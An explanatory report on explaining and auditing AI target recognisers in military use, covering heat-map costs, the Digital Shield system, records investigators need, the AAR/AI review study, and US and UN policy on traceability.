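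Any comparison of maps like this one leaves out the objects that the detector missed, because a missed object produces no map. A tester who looked only at the maps could therefore think the recogniser works well on blurred images, even though the missed objects lower its accuracy figures.

### Why testers make only a few maps

Many JATIC tools can run on entire datasets, but the checkmaite tutorial tells users to apply XAITK only to an interesting subset. One reason is that XAITK needs a lot of computing. At 1,000 masks per image, a test set of 10,000 images would need 10 million runs of the model, which would take more than three days at 35 runs a second. The other reason is that a person has to interpret the maps, which would take 83 hours at one map per image and 30 seconds per map.

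A sample chosen for its problems, such as images on which an adversarial attack succeeded, can't show how common a problem is. Even if 15 of 20 maps from such a sample highlight the ground, the recogniser may rely on the ground in only a small share of ordinary images.

Testers can find that share without making more maps by replacing the ground in all 10,000 images and running the recogniser once on each. At the same speed, this would take less than five minutes of computing, plus the time to edit the images. If the maps had pointed to the wrong change, the test would show no effect and the testers could try a different one.

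### Detecting first and explaining later

A console can't wait for 1,000 runs, but it can keep up with live video if detection and explanation run separately. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, describe a system of this kind called Digital Shield. Its detector looks for 12 classes in aerial images, including tanks, artillery and civilian vehicles, and processes 35 frames a second. A second module calculates SHAP attributions (estimated Shapley values) only in three situations:

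- The detection belongs to a priority class, such as weapon, tank, artillery or aircraft.
- Its confidence is in an uncertain range, for example 0.4 to 0.6.
- The operator asks for an explanation.

The priority list determines which mistakes the operator gets help with. A civilian vehicle labelled "tank" would trigger an explanation at any confidence, which might prevent a wrongful strike, but a tank labelled "civilian vehicle" with a confidence of 0.9 would not trigger one.

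The speed of 35 frames a second applies to detection, and Al-Omari and colleagues don't report how long an explanation takes. If an explanation required 1,000 runs of the detector at that speed on the same graphics card, it would take up about 29 seconds of detection time. Preventing explanations from delaying detection therefore requires a second processor or software that gives detection priority.

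The explanation also describes an old frame. If it takes three seconds to produce, the detector has processed another 105 frames by then, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second is 30 metres further on. The map might colour an empty stretch of road if it were laid over the live video, so the software has to save the original frame and show the map on that. The operator then has to match the still image to the live video.

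A map that appears after three seconds doesn't help an operator who must act within two. It might still come in time to stop a second shot, or to warn other crews that the recogniser is misreading a type of vehicle. It could also mislead an inquiry if the log contains the map but not the time it appeared, because investigators may think the operator saw the warning in time and ignored it.

Al-Omari and colleagues suggest that operators could use the maps to dismiss a "truck" that is really a shadow, or to tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones by their antennas and turrets. They didn't test this with operators or measure the quality of the explanations, leaving both to later work. Their printed example is an aircraft that the detector identified correctly, so it can't show whether a map would expose a mistake.

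### What to record for an inquiry

To explain a past recognition, investigators need at least five things:

- The input, meaning the sensor data as the recogniser received it, because compressing an image for storage can change its score.
- The exact version of the model, which the supplier may have replaced since.
- The settings, including the detection threshold and, for a heat map, the number of masks, the filling and the random seed (the number that determines which masks the software generates).
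- The full output, with the box, the time and the scores of all the classes, including the runner-up.
- What the operator saw and did, including when an explanation appeared and whether the operator opened it.

Investigators should take the settings from the running software, not its manual. The checkmaite tutorial recommends filling hidden areas with the dataset's average grey, which has red, green and blue values of 111, 112 and 111 for its example images. But one of its code samples uses 111, 112 and 11, which is olive. If a unit had copied that sample, investigators who assumed it had followed the recommendation would recalculate a different map from the one on the screen.

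Recording only the detections takes little storage. An uncompressed 640 by 640 pixel colour image takes up about 1.2 megabytes, so 5,000 of them a day would need about 6 gigabytes. But if the recogniser failed to detect a group of civilians near a target, that record wouldn't contain the frames in which it missed them. Saving every frame at 35 a second would take about 3.7 terabytes per camera per day. Lossless compression or keeping only the minutes around each strike would reduce this.

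### Why a later explanation may differ

Even with the same image and model, a heat map made with random masks is an estimate. Suppose that each region is visible in half of the masked copies, and the software rates a region by how much higher the average score is when it is visible. The typical error of a rating is then roughly:

error = 2σ / √N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of masks. If σ is 0.3, the error is 0.042 with 200 masks and 0.019 with 1,000. If the turret's true rating is 0.03 higher than the mud's, the mud would still rank above the turret about 31% of the time with a new set of 200 masks, and about 13% of the time with 1,000.

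Saving the random seed should reproduce the same masks, but checkmaite's tutorial warns that results can differ slightly when several processing threads generate the masks at once. The tutorial describes this as important only for people who need an exact comparison with past results, which investigators are likely to need.

Hardware can also change an attribution map. Digital Shield ran on a workstation graphics card, and a drone version would have to store its numbers less precisely to save power. Al-Omari and colleagues warn that the lower precision could change the attributions, so an investigator who ran the full-precision model in an office might see a cleaner map than the drone's operator did.

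It is safest to save the displayed map both as a picture and as numbers, because XAITK's reports colour each map on its own scale, so the same red can stand for different values on two maps. Investigators may then want a second map made with many more masks, which is a better guide to what the model used. It would be unfair to judge the operator by this second map, because the operator saw only the first.

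### Do unexplained recognisers hinder inquiries?

States are expected to investigate possible violations of the laws of war, and a recogniser that nobody can explain might make this harder. Suppose the recogniser labels a bus "tank" and a crew destroys it. If investigators can't tell whether it responded to the shape of the bus, the snow around it or a fault in the camera, they may not know whether the mistake will happen again or whether testers or commanders should have foreseen it.

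However, good records and further tests can answer much of this without a heat map. Suppose investigators run the saved model on 200 other images of buses, and it labels 2 of the 100 buses on bare ground as tanks and 35 of the 100 in snow. This shows that the mistake was part of a pattern, and the investigators can then check whether the test reports mentioned snow and who had read them. A heat map of the destroyed bus might have led them to try snow sooner, but it couldn't have provided the two error rates.

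Investigators may need information that an explanation of the recogniser's label can't provide, such as how old the intelligence was, why nobody checked a second sensor, or how long the crew had to decide. An explanation that was on the screen at the time is still important evidence, because it may have persuaded the operator whether or not it accurately described how the model chose the label.

The objection seems right to put saving the input and the model ahead of explanations. With both, investigators can calculate as many explanations as they like and test each one, whereas they can't check a heat map saved on its own. If the recogniser is opaque, they may still be unsure why snow caused the error, but that hinders an inquiry much less than a missing model does.

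### After-Action Review for AI

Investigators with good records still need an orderly way to go through them. In the 1970s the US Army developed the after-action review, a guided discussion in which a unit works out what happened in an exercise and what to learn from it. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, describe how a team at Oregon State University adapted it for AI with money from DARPA's programme. A facilitator runs the review, and one or more assessors judge the AI:

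1. The facilitator defines the domain, including its rules.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor identifies what did happen.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what to learn from that decision.
7. After the last decision, an assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

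For the bus, the assessors would establish in the third step that the correct label was "bus", and in the fourth that the recogniser had output "tank". They would use heat maps and class scores in the fifth step, after agreeing on what went wrong.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the method on 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. The participants watched an AI lose a game based on StarCraft II and looked for flaws in its reasoning at two points. Everyone saw the same explanation, a diagram of some of the moves the AI had considered and what it expected to follow. The diagrams contained ten flaws, which the researchers had found in the AI's real behaviour and sometimes exaggerated. For example, the AI expected a building to produce two new soldiers in a round when it could produce only one.

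A coin toss put 33 people in the review group and 32 in the comparison group. Both groups predicted the AI's next move and described what it did. The review group also had to say why it did so and what they would change, and had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another. Recall in the table is the share of the ten flaws that a person found, and precision is the share of a person's reports that identified one:

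| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People usually find more faults by raising more false alarms, so an improvement in both measures is encouraging. People in the review group found an average of 2.3 of the ten flaws, compared with 0.8 in the other group. Khanna and colleagues write that the review group was almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the share of flaws found rose only about threefold.

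The review group also spent significantly more time on the task, which may account for some of the gain. Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the flaws, and over four-fifths of their reports didn't match any of them. They knew beforehand that the AI would lose, much as investigators know something has gone wrong. Both decisions they examined contained five flaws, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a review leads people to find fault with a sound decision.

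The result may not apply to heat maps. The diagram came from the search the AI had used to choose its move, so people could compare its predictions with the rules of the game. A heat map makes no prediction that an assessor could check this way. The same team had run an earlier experiment with 124 people and a simpler game. Only the combination of heat maps and bars showing the AI's expected rewards gave people a significantly better understanding than no explanation.

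The method helps people assess an AI, but it has no rules of evidence and doesn't establish whether anyone broke the law. A force could use it to decide which faults to investigate further, or to review a recogniser's near misses before one leads to an inquiry.

### What official texts require

US policy on autonomy in weapons comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires the technology and data behind a weapon to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". How far designers must go to meet this requirement depends on the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

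The wording "explainable by" people seems to mean that staff must be able to explain the technology. Good documentation and test results might meet this better than a heat map for every detection. "Auditable" is closer to a requirement for records, but the clause doesn't list any.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. No published update is known. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention traceability or explainability. Its definition of controllability includes the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, which would be difficult without some kind of log. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend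 on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help investigators establish which version of a model was running.

International talks have focused on weapons that act without a person. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A recogniser whose labels a person reviews before each strike would probably fall outside that description. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, and acknowledges that this would need a new definition.

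In March 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked negotiators to restore language on traceability and explainability to the draft, arguing that people can't understand a weapon's effects without them. The experts reviewed another version in June, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the meeting documents. They adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The report sets out elements for a future instrument but doesn't settle what kind, so it doesn't oblige any force to keep records. A buyer who wants to replay a recogniser's decisions would be wise to write the five kinds of record into the contract, along with the right to keep a working copy of every version of the model.
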